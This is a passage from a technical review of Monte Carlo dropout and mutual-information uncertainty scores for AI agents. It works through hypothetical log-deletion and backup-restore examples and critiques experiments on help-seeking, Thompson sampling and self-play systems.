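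Schweighofer and colleagues also grant that the average often approximates the truth well for neural networks and keeps the measure finite. If the agent samples its actions from p̄, the average is also the policy it follows.

### Whether two kinds of uncertainty are enough

Bickford Smith and colleagues think the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too coarse. Researchers have used "epistemic uncertainty" for the entropy of the parameters, for mutual information and for the long-run gain from unlimited data, and these quantities can differ a lot. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting instead from a decision and its possible losses, and defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the action that looks best under current beliefs.

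Suppose a wrong deletion has a loss of 100, an unnecessary question has a loss of 1, and the probability that the logs matter is 0.001. Deleting has an expected loss of 0.1 and asking has one of 0.999, so deleting is better. Knowing whether the logs matter would reduce the expected loss to zero, so the value of that information is 0.1. If a wrong deletion instead has a loss of 100,000, asking is better and the value of the information is 0.999. The score is the same in both cases because it depends only on the action probabilities.

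Another test of the division is whether the two estimates vary independently. More training data should lower the epistemic estimate but leave the aleatoric estimate unchanged, since it does not make the test images less ambiguous. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of a standard dataset. The aleatoric estimate (average entropy) fell from 0.71 to 0.05 of its maximum. The epistemic estimate (mutual information) rose from 0.23 to 0.33 when the share of data went from 1% to 2%, before falling to 0.07.

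In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty on photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. They found rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, including Monte Carlo dropout. They estimate that a correlation of at most 0.45 is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites such results as evidence that the two estimates often capture the same thing in practice.

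De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) argue in reply, in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, that correlation is the wrong test. If ambiguous states also tend to be unfamiliar, accurate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty should be correlated. They therefore changed one source of uncertainty at a time, by reducing the training data or by assigning random labels to some examples.

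Random labels had little effect on mutual information, as they should. But the average entropy rose as the training set grew, when it should have stayed constant. Wimmer and colleagues had seen it fall, possibly because de Jong and colleagues trained for more epochs on smaller datasets. In both experiments, the average entropy, which is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty, depended on how much the models had learned. De Jong and colleagues still found that the entropy-based split separated the two sources of uncertainty better than the alternative they tested. The epistemic estimate from an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet passed both of their tests, but its aleatoric estimate did not.

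The formula also links the two terms, because the score must be zero whenever every mask gives even odds. That zero is correct if the masks give even odds because both actions were common in training, but wrong if they do so because nothing in training bears on the state.

Jain and Bates concede that mutual information has drawbacks but defend it as having a strong conceptual foundation and working well in practice. Its record in active learning fits the information-gain interpretation, but that interpretation gives less support for using mutual information to decide whether an agent should act.

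### Four policies

The table compares the score with the expected loss in four situations where the policies within each half of the posterior share an action distribution. The loss is 100 for a wrong deletion or a failed restore, 1 for an unnecessary question, and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is calculated for an agent that samples its action from p̄.

| Situation | Probability of the first action under each half | Score (nats) | Expected loss |
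|---|---|---|---|
| All masks share a false belief | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0 | 99 |
| Two actions are equally good | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.637 | 0 |
| Masks agree for incompatible reasons | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Training made the policy near-deterministic | 0.999 and 0.999 | 0 | 49 |

**A shared false belief.** The logs belong to the in-house tool, but every mask gives RUN a probability of 0.99. Misleading data can produce this kind of agreement even with an exact posterior. Suppose the policy starts with a uniform prior over the probability of RUN and learns from a thousand demonstrations in which careless operators deleted such logs. The average probability of RUN is then 0.999, and the score is 0.0004 nats.

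This example also shows how the information-gain argument can fail. The score averages the information gain over possible labels, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and the policy assigns nearly all the probability to RUN. If a competent operator showed that ASK was correct, the beliefs after that label would diverge from the earlier ones by 0.42 nats, about a thousand times the expected amount. The label would be very informative, but the score is too low to justify requesting it.

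**Equally good actions.** The logs are worthless and the user does not mind a question, so both actions have zero loss. Half the masks strongly favour RUN and half strongly favour ASK, which gives a score of 0.637 nats. This score correctly indicates that more demonstrations would reveal which action operators usually take, but an agent that stopped to resolve the disagreement would waste the user's time.

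The score also doesn't depend on which actions the masks disagree about. It is 0.637 nats whether the disagreement is between reading a file and listing a directory or between reading the file and deleting it. Toure and Stephens address this by splitting the score into one contribution per outcome, ½ Var[p_k(a)] / p̄(a), as in the approximation for small disagreements. They tested this on photographs of diabetic patients' eyes, where missing a severe case is much worse than a false alarm. Referring patients according to the contributions from severe grades lowered their measure of missed severe cases by 34.7% compared with mutual information. A developer could similarly look at the contribution from deletion alone.

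Dropout masks can lead to the same action for incompatible reasons. Suppose the policy represents some logs as copies of files on a backup server under half the masks, and as leftovers from a finished test under the other half. Deleting the logs is fine in both cases, so a low score is appropriate for this decision. Suppose the user then asks whether to switch off the backup server. If the deleted logs were copies, the server holds the only remaining originals. The probability of switching it off could now be 0.01 under the first half of the masks and 0.99 under the second, which gives a score of 0.637 nats.

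By the chain rule, the score for both actions together is 0 + 0.637, because the deletion gives no information about the mask. Scoring a sequence of actions can therefore detect missing knowledge that scoring only the first action would miss. If both representations are false and the tool needs the logs, the score for the deletion is still zero, but the loss is 99.

A policy can be nearly deterministic even when the right action is uncertain. Suppose an agent has to restore a database from one of two backups, exactly one of which is intact, and in 51% of such cases it is the first. A policy trained to imitate the correct choices would give the first backup a probability of about 0.51. A policy trained to maximise successful restores should choose the first backup every time, because that fails slightly less often. *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)*, a forum post,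 makes the same point about a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. Every model trained to bet on the coin will bet on heads, so an ensemble shows no uncertainty.

Total uncertainty does not reveal the risk either, because the action distribution now describes what the agent will do and no longer what it could predict about the outcome. If the average probability of choosing the first backup is 0.999, total uncertainty is 0.008 nats and the score can be no higher, even though the entropy of which backup is intact is 0.693 nats.

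Training of this kind does not always lower the score. If half the masks have log-odds of 1 and half have 3, multiplying the log-odds by five lowers the score from 0.050 to 0.002 nats, because both halves then choose the same action almost every time. If the log-odds are 1 and −1, the same change raises the score from 0.111 to 0.653 nats. Enough sharpening therefore lowers the score when the masks favour the same action to different degrees, and raises it when they favour different actions. Disagreement over which action to choose can matter little in practice. If the first backup's chance of being intact is 51% under half the posterior and 49% under the other half, reward-maximising policies would choose different backups and the score would be 0.693 nats, even though the choice hardly affects the expected loss.

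### Facts outside the parameters

An agent could find out which backup is intact by checking the files, but not by training on more data from other databases, so the uncertainty is aleatoric under the parameter-based definition. The same is true of the ambiguous request to delete "old logs". If every dropout mask gives each of the two possible deletions a probability of 0.5, the score is zero.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, propose a wider definition. Epistemic uncertainty is whatever an available experiment can reduce, and an experiment can be a question to the user, a search or a different prompt. With C for the answer, the uncertainty that a question can remove is

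I(A; C | s) = H(p(A | s)) − E_C[H(p(A | s, C))].

If each answer makes the matching deletion 99% probable, the difference is 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637 nats. Calculating it requires only one network, because the variation comes from possible answers instead of dropout masks. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that earlier researchers calculated the same difference for ambiguous questions but called it aleatoric, even though they proposed reducing it by asking the user.

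The two approaches fit together. If the developer runs every mask with every possible answer, the chain rule gives

I(A; C, M | s) = I(A; C | s) + I(A; M | s, C).

The first term is what the answer would reveal, and the second is the disagreement between masks that would remain after it. For the old logs, the second term is zero if the policy responds to the answer in the same way under every mask. If the second term were high, asking the user about dates would not be enough to resolve the disagreement.

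The formula assumes that the action distribution without an answer equals the average over possible answers, but a language model's outputs may not satisfy this. Suppose the model gives one deletion a probability of 0.9 without an answer, which has an entropy of 0.325 nats, and 0.5 after each answer, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Subtracting the second entropy from the first gives −0.368 nats, but mutual information cannot be negative. Computing the first term from the action distribution averaged over answers avoids this.

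The developer also needs a list of possible answers and their probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that a language model can simulate them. But a model with no information about the in-house tool may never generate the answer "another program needs those files". If all the answers it does generate favour deletion, the calculated value of asking will be low.

Some uncertainty comes from neither the parameters nor the prompt. The forum post argues that disagreement between models measures how consistently one training procedure produces the same result, but not uncertainty about whether that procedure was the right one. If the reward counts freed disk space and ignores lost data, every model trained on it may learn to delete data, and even an exact posterior given that reward would not reveal the problem.

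### Low scores, correct actions and safe actions

The score compares the masks with one another and never with the correct action. Let p* be the distribution of actions that competent operators would take in state s. The average divergence of the masks from p* splits into two parts:

(1/K) Σ_k KL(p_k ‖ p*) = (1/K) Σ_k KL(p_k ‖ p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ p*).

The first part on the right is the score. Alamri and colleagues call the second part grounding and note that computing it generally requires knowing the truth. In the shared false belief case, suppose competent operators would delete the logs 1% of the time, while every mask gives deletion a probability of 0.99. The score is then zero and the grounding term is 4.50 nats. The error would still not show up in the score if we added masks or drew them from a better posterior given the same misleading data. Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise argue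 that developers cannot tell whether to trust a model from its uncertainty alone and need to compare its predictions with outside evidence.

An action can also be unsafe when the policy's probabilities are accurate. Suppose every mask gives deletion a probability of 0.99, and deletion is harmless in 99% of such cases. The score and the grounding term are then both zero. If a wrong deletion destroys records worth 10,000, deleting has an expected loss of 100, while asking has a loss of at most 1.

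## Uses in asking for help, exploration and training

Several systems act on the disagreement between dropout masks. Some ask for help when it is high, some use it to explore untested actions, and others turn it into a reward during training. Good results from such a system don't necessarily support the disagreement score, because the system may not use the epistemic term at all, or the researchers may have changed several things at once.

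### Asking for help

The idea is older than language-model agents. In DropoutDAgger (2017), Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer trained a controller, the novice, to imitate an expert, and used dropout to sample several actions from it in each state. If enough of these actions were close to the expert's, the novice kept control; otherwise the expert took over. On a simulated running robot and a simple driving task, this worked better and more safely than earlier versions of the same training method. Because the rule compares the novice's actions with the expert's, it can catch an error that all dropout masks share, which mutual information cannot. But it needs the expert's action in every state, so it doesn't save the expert any work.

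*When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help an agent only when the agent is uncertain. The agent plays FrozenLake, a grid game in which it has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. Its policy is a small network trained for this game with PPO. This network uses dropout, and the language model does not. At each step, the policy network makes 100 passes at a dropout rate of 0.2. If the uncertainty measured from these passes reaches a threshold τ, the system sends the language model the policy's suggested move and a description of the surrounding tiles. The language model then chooses the move.

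The system, called ASK, computes both parts of the uncertainty:

U_e = (1/K) Σ_k KL(p_k ‖ p̄) and U_a = (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k).

The first is the mutual-information score in its divergence form. But the agent asks for help when U_e + U_a ≥ τ, and

U_e + U_a = [H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k)] + (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k) = H(p̄).

Adding the two terms undoes the subtraction that defines the score, so the agent decides whether to ask for help based only on total uncertainty. It would treat the harmless logs and the in-house tool's logs the same.

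The 100 passes can therefore affect the decision to ask for help only through their average distribution, which may be close to the distribution from a single pass without dropout. In the earlier example of a policy with one weight, the entropy is 0.365 nats for the pass without dropout and 0.401 nats for the average over masks.

ASK brought no clear gain on maps of the size used in training. The policy alone had an average reward of 0.79 on 8×8 maps. None of the seven language models raised this, and the one with 3 billion parameters lowered it to 0.71. The models that did not lower the reward almost always confirmed the policy's move.

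Monteiro and colleagues then tested a policy trained on 8×8 maps on smaller ones, where it almost never reached the goal. With a language model of 32 or 72 billion parameters, the reward rose to 0.95 on 4×4 maps. On 7×7 maps, it was 0.58 with the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.68 with the 72-billion-parameter model.

In all these transfer tests, the uncertainty was above the threshold at every step, so the language model was in control throughout. A rule that always asked would have produced the same result. The gain is therefore not evidence about whether total or epistemic uncertainty is useful for choosing when to ask.

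With the 32-billion-parameter model on 7×7 maps, the agent never asked for help on the validation maps and always asked on the test maps, although both sets were the same size. The most likely explanation is that the two runs used different thresholds, though one could still argue that the policy had recognised the whole map as unfamiliar.

Monteiro and colleagues credit the combination of policy and language model, because language models alone scored close to zero on test maps of the sizes used in training. In the transfer tests, however, the policy only suggested moves, and the successful models overrode about half of them. Giving the language model random suggestions on the same maps would show whether the policy's suggestions helped.

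### Two successors with opposite rules

In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) use only the epistemic term, because aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible. They again apply dropout to the game-playing policy. While the policy plays, a 2-billion-parameter language model prepares a complete plan in the background. If the epistemic term, measured as mutual information, exceeds 0.1 nats, the agent pauses and waits for the plan.

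They chose this threshold because the score averaged about 0.09 on validation maps, and they interpret that average as the policy's normal level on familiar states. But the policy had not trained on those maps, so the average doesn't measure the score on familiar states. A threshold just above the average may also open the gate in a large share of ordinary states.

The table shows the average reward of this system, called PACT, and of three alternatives. On slippery maps, some moves go in an unintended direction.

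| Method | 6×6 | 6×6, slippery | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Language model alone | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| ASK, with the same language model | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| PACT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

PACT did better than ASK in all three settings, but this isn't evidence that the epistemic term helped, because PACT also uses a simulator of the game to reject plans that lead into a hole or miss the goal. On a map that isn't slippery, a plan that passes this check will succeed however uncertain the policy is. Once such a plan is ready, the agent follows it even if the score is low. Gavenski and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to committing to checked plans, and none of their runs changes only the uncertainty measure.

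Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) return to total uncertainty in *ASK in the Dark*. They defend this choice by arguing that a language model with more context may be able to remove uncertainty that the policy could never remove by training. Their system, ASK+, uses dropout in a small PPO policy that has no memory and sees only part of its surroundings. The language model receives a richer prompt, which in the navigation tasks includes a map of the area explored so far and a record of past moves.

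In FourRooms, where the agent searches a 19×19 grid but sees only a 7×7 section at a time, the policy alone succeeded in 53% of episodes and ASK+ in 70%. ASK, which uses a simpler prompt, reached 54% to 55%. In DoorKey, where the agent has to find a key and open a door, the policy alone succeeded in 89% of episodes and ASK+ in 93%. With 100 episodes each, the standard error of the DoorKey difference is about 4 percentage points if the episodes are independent, so chance could easily explain it. The 17-point difference between ASK+ and the policy alone in FourRooms is about 2.5 standard errors.

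Most of the FourRooms gain seems to come from the prompt. With the same smaller language model, threshold and uncertainty measure, success was 54% with a basic prompt, 55% after adding the map and history, and 70% after also allowing a brief reasoning step.

The policy succeeded in 70% of FourRooms episodes when it consulted the smaller language model at a fifth of the steps, which was better than the policy did alone and better than the 34% the language model achieved when it made every decision. This is evidence for dividing the work between the two, but it doesn't show that entropy picked the right steps to ask at, because there was no comparison with asking at random.

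Monteiro and colleagues also tested weaker policies, saved earlier in training. In FourRooms, the weakest queried the smaller language model at 55% of steps, compared with 20% for the fully trained policy. They conclude that the system adapts to the policy's quality without recalibration. But they selected a different threshold for each version, 0.35 for the weakest and 0.48 for the fully trained one, so the thresholds could account for part of the difference.

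### Choosing between total and epistemic uncertainty

The quantity an agent should use depends on what the helper knows. The table applies a threshold of 0.1 nats to four versions of the log-clearing task.

| State | Total (nats) | Epistemic (nats) | Rule that asks | Is help useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless logs, where both actions are fine | 0.693 | 0.0003 | Total only | No |
| Logs of the in-house tool | 0.693 | 0.429 | Both | Yes, if the helper knows the tool |
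| "Old logs" has two possible meanings | 0.693 | 0 | Total only | Yes, if the helper is the user |
| Every mask wrongly gives RUN 0.99 | 0.056 | 0 | Neither | Yes, if the helper knows better |

If questions should be kept to a minimum and the helper knows only what further training would have taught the policy, the epistemic term is in principle the better choice, because using it avoids questions about harmless logs. If the helper has information that the policy cannot see, the epistemic term can be low in the cases where asking is most useful.

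In the third task of *ASK in the Dark*, the agent sees one playing card and predicts whether the next will be higher or lower. The policy has no memory, so it cannot know which cards have gone, however much it is trained. The language model's prompt includes the probabilities for the next card, computed from the remaining deck. For a well-trained policy, the mutual information could be close to zero even when the language model's help would be useful. The argument for total uncertainty is sound here, although the measured gain was small, from 72% to 74% correct.

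The same argument weakens the case for dropout. One ordinary pass can give total uncertainty without masks or any of the four premises. Dropout is then worth the extra computation only if it makes the average distribution more accurate. In the earlier calibration tests on fine-tuned language models, it barely improved that accuracy.

Neither measure indicates how good the helper is. ASK set the threshold separately for each language model by searching for the value that gave the best reward. With four actions, the maximum possible value is 1.39 nats. The chosen thresholds averaged above 0.9 nats for models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, whose advice often did harm, and 0.48 nats for the 72-billion-parameter model. The threshold therefore partly corrected for bad advice, and a developer who replaced the helper would need to change it, even if the policy stayed the same.

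### Dropout in the language model

In an older study, *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024) applied Monte Carlo dropout to a language model that chooses actions. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to advise a second agent that was learning with PPO to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. BERT learned from 21,500 states labelled with the best action and reached 90% accuracy.

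The agent drew its actions from a mixture:

P(a) = (1 − u) P_BERT(a) + u P_agent(a),

where P_BERT is the average over dropout masks and u is the entropy of that average. This requires an entropy scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When BERT is certain, the agent follows its advice, and when BERT is uncertain, the agent relies more on its own policy. The weight u is again total uncertainty, and mutual information plays no role.

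Shoaeinaeini and Harrison used a dropout rate of 0.1, as in BERT's original training, but left dropout off during fine-tuning. The disagreement between masks may therefore partly reflect sensitivity to missing units, as with other models trained without dropout.

The main result, the area under the reward curve over 3,040 episodes, was 4318.65 with dropout, 4240.22 with BERT's ordinary output, and 938.24 without advice. Most of the benefit came from having an adviser at all. Dropout added 78.43, or 1.8%, which is about 0.026 reward per episode.

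All runs used the same random seed, so they started from the same conditions, but a small change in the advice soon leads to different actions, training data and policies. Late in training, the dropout version earned about 1.6 per episode, so an agent that found a good strategy 49 episodes earlier by chance would gain about as much as the whole difference. The study gives no estimate of how much the area varies between seeds, so the result is compatible with a small benefit, no effect or a small harm.

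Even a reliable difference would not isolate the effect of the uncertainty estimate, because averaging over masks changes both the advice and the weight u. One could separate the two effects by taking the advice from the average and the weight from an ordinary pass, and then doing the reverse.

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison scored both versions of the entropy directly. The calibration error was 0.16 for the ordinary pass and 0.15 with dropout. When the advice was wrong, the entropy exceeded 50% in 76% of cases for the ordinary pass and 80% with dropout. They present this as better detection of bad advice, but they don't report how often the entropy exceeded 50% when the advice was correct. Averaging different distributions tends to raise entropy for correct advice too, so dropout could increase the figure without making entropy any better at distinguishing wrong advice from correct advice.

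### Exploration by Thompson sampling

An agent that learns from its own choices needs to try actions whose value is uncertain, and Thompson sampling is one way to make it do so. The agent draws one set of parameters from its posterior, takes the action that would be best if those parameters were correct, observes the result and updates the posterior. The probability that it chooses an action therefore equals the posterior probability that the action is best.

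With dropout, a single random mask replaces the draw from the posterior. Suppose a moderator decides whether to publish a comment, and withholding it always gives a reward of 0.5. The predicted reward for publishing is 0.8 under three masks in ten and 0.3 under the others, which averages 0.45. If the moderator uses the average, it will never publish, so it will never find out whether it was wrong. If it instead draws one mask per decision, it will publish 30% of the time.

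Drawing more masks and averaging their outputs would remove the exploration. The agent also doesn't need to compute mutual information, because the disagreement between masks already makes its choices vary. In this example, each mask picks one action with certainty, so the average entropy is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the 30/70 split, 0.611 nats.

Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024). They replaced its output layer with one that predicts the reward for publishing a text and for withholding it. Withholding a text earned 0.5, publishing an acceptable one earned 1, and publishing a toxic one earned −0.5. The agent received 32 texts per round for 100 rounds and learned only from the outcomes of its own choices.

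If a share q of the texts is toxic, publishing everything gives an average reward of 1 − 1.5q. In the first dataset, where q is 0.36, this is 0.46, slightly less than the reward for withholding everything. An agent can therefore easily settle on withholding, from which it learns nothing about the texts. Some runs without exploration did get stuck on a suboptimal action.

Felicioni and colleagues measured regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy, over 20 runs per dataset. On two of the four datasets, Thompson sampling with dropout had lower regret than always choosing the action with the higher predicted reward. On the other two, the methods had about equal regret. The dropout rate was 0.1, as in GPT-2's original training.

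This comparison isolates the effect of dropout better than most. The two agents differed only in whether dropout stayed on when they made decisions, so the gain must come from the variation between masks at that point. It could still be a benefit of randomness in general, since the study did not include an agent that ignores its predictions and acts at random a few percent of the time. On all four datasets, the lowest regret came from a different form of Thompson sampling, which computes a Gaussian posterior for the last layer only.

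*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) used small networks to compare more than fifty versions of such algorithms, including agents that occasionally took random actions. The table gives the average rank of the best and worst versions of each of four methods, where lower is better.

| Method | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|
| Network without added exploration | 28.7 | 30.7 |
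| The same with occasional random actions | 23.2 | 24.4 |
| Thompson sampling with dropout | 20.3 | 30.5 |
| Bayesian regression on the last layer | 17.4 | 22.4 |

The best dropout version did slightly better than random exploration, and the worst was no better than a network without added exploration. Riquelme and colleagues regret not testing a network with dropout only in training, because without that test they could not tell whether dropout improved exploration or just the network itself. Felicioni and colleagues make this comparison for GPT-2.

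Riquelme and colleagues also designed a problem that requires exploration. One action always gives a reward of about 1.2. Another gives about 50 in a small part of the input space, and elsewhere the alternatives give about 1. The first version of dropout did worse than the plain network, and a tuned version did better but fell well short of the best methods. There is seldom a reason for predictions to vary across dropout masks when they concern a large reward that the network has never seen.

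At a fixed dropout rate, the opposite problem can appear later in learning, because different masks may still lead to different actions as data accumulate. If one mask in ten leads to the wrong action because it drops an important unit, the agent may keep choosing that action a tenth of the time.

Each decision in these tests was independent of the others, so using a new dropout mask for each one was appropriate. An agent working on a 30-step task should keep the same mask throughout. If the agent would restore the first backup under half the masks and the second under the other half, changing masks midway could leave it with parts of both backups.

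### Disagreement as a training signal

In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) reward some simulated cars for making others uncertain. All cars share one policy network with about 780,000 parameters and a dropout rate of 0.2. The policy chooses among 91 combinations of acceleration and steering. In each episode, half the cars are "probing" agents, and the other half just try to drive well. The probing cars are meant to find situations that the policy handles badly, so that training covers them.

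A car's uncertainty is the mutual information between its action and the dropout mask, computed with K = 5 masks, plus the standard deviation across masks of the predicted value of its situation. This is one of the few systems that use the epistemic term itself. Using five masks makes the score too low on average, but this matters less than it would if the score were compared with a threshold, because the score only has to rise and fall with disagreement between masks.

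A probing car's reward is the average change in its three nearest neighbours' uncertainty since the previous step. If a neighbour's uncertainty goes from 0.1 to 0.4 and back to 0.1, the rewards of +0.3 and −0.3 cancel, apart from discounting. Marvi and colleagues rewarded the change in uncertainty, not its level, so that probing cars would not just drive up to cars whose uncertainty was already high. But a probing car can still gain reward overall by moving away before its neighbour's uncertainty falls again.

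After training, all cars drive with a single pass and no dropout. On the Waymo dataset used for training, 99.41% of cars reached their goal without a collision, compared with 99.29% after ordinary self-play. The gain was larger on two other datasets, nuPlan (99.12% against 97.97%) and Argoverse 2 (82.39% against 78.03%). These are averages over four seeds. On Waymo, overall collisions were slightly more frequent with the new method, at 2.25% against 1.92%.

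The comparison policy was trained without dropout and had no input that assigned roles. Dropout was designed to reduce overfitting, so it could improve performance on new datasets by itself. Having half the cars behave unusually could also help, whatever they were rewarded for. To attribute the improvement to mutual information, one would need a comparison policy that keeps the dropout and roles but rewards the probing cars for raising the entropy of their neighbours' ordinary action distributions.

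Marvi and colleagues also found that the tenth of cars with the highest uncertainty scores failed 14.8 times as often as the tenth with the lowest. The score is therefore a good indicator of difficulty, but this result doesn't show that the difficulty came from missing knowledge, because a crowded junction can be hard however much the policy has been trained there.

*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (Riaz, Umer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same entropy difference to a language model, but replaces dropout masks with LoRA adapters. The system keeps training Qwen3-8B while it searches for solutions to a mathematical problem. The aim is one very good solution rather than many decent ones. Five adapters share the fixed base model. For each token of a proposed solution, the system computes the mutual information between the token and the adapter. It averages the highest 7% of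 these values and adds a bonus for solutions with a high average.

The adapters trained on the same solutions and rewards, and at first they became almost identical within two to three epochs, with disagreement scores below 0.001. Riaz and colleagues therefore added a loss term that pushes the adapters to respond to different directions in their input. This kept the mutual information thousands of times higher and the solutions more varied. On three of four problems, the best solution was better than that of an earlier system that used one adapter.

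The collapse shows that adapters can agree because they went through the same training, even if the model has not learned the answer. The added term creates another problem, because its strength partly determines how much the adapters disagree, as the drop rate does for masks. Training can still bring the adapters' predictions together where the rewards determine the answer, so disagreement may still help identify where the rewards do not.

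The effect of the bonus is also hard to separate from the effects of the other changes. Five different adapters take turns proposing solutions, which increases variety even without a bonus. The right comparison would keep the five adapters and the added loss term, and base the bonus on the entropy of the adapters' average prediction. As with the use of dropout scores to skip updates in *Distilling What Matters*, a better final result doesn't show which part of the system caused it.

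### The missing control

For systems that ask for help, a simple control would test whether dropout is necessary. The developer runs the same policy once with dropout off, and the agent asks for help when the entropy of the output distribution is high. The trained weights, helper, prompt and test episodes stay the same. The developer sets the threshold for each measure on separate validation episodes so that the agent asks equally often under each. Otherwise, a measure could score better only because the agent asked more often.

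Four versions are enough to locate the source of a gain:

| The agent asks according to | Passes per decision | What an improvement over the row above would show |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, at the same rate | 1 | – |
| Entropy of one ordinary pass | 1 | The policy's own probabilities identify good moments to ask |
| H(p̄) over K masks | K | Averaging over masks helps |
| Mutual information over K masks | K | Subtracting the shared spread helps |

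ASK, PACT and ASK+ lack this set of comparisons. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison came closest by running their system with and without dropout, but they used one random seed and did not test mutual information.

The control could well show no difference. If two measures rank the states in the same order and the agent asks for help equally often with either, it asks in the same states. With two actions, this would more or less happen if dropout's spread were as flat as in the regression tests, and the dropout version would make nearly the same decisions with K times the compute. A developer can check for this before running any episodes by counting the states in which the measures lead to different decisions.

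If they do differ, the test needs more than the usual 100 episodes. It needs about 800 independent episodes for each measure to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 89% to 93%, the size of the DoorKey difference. Using the same starting positions for all versions may reduce this number. The developer should also repeat the test with several separately trained policies, because a result from one policy may depend on its particular training run.
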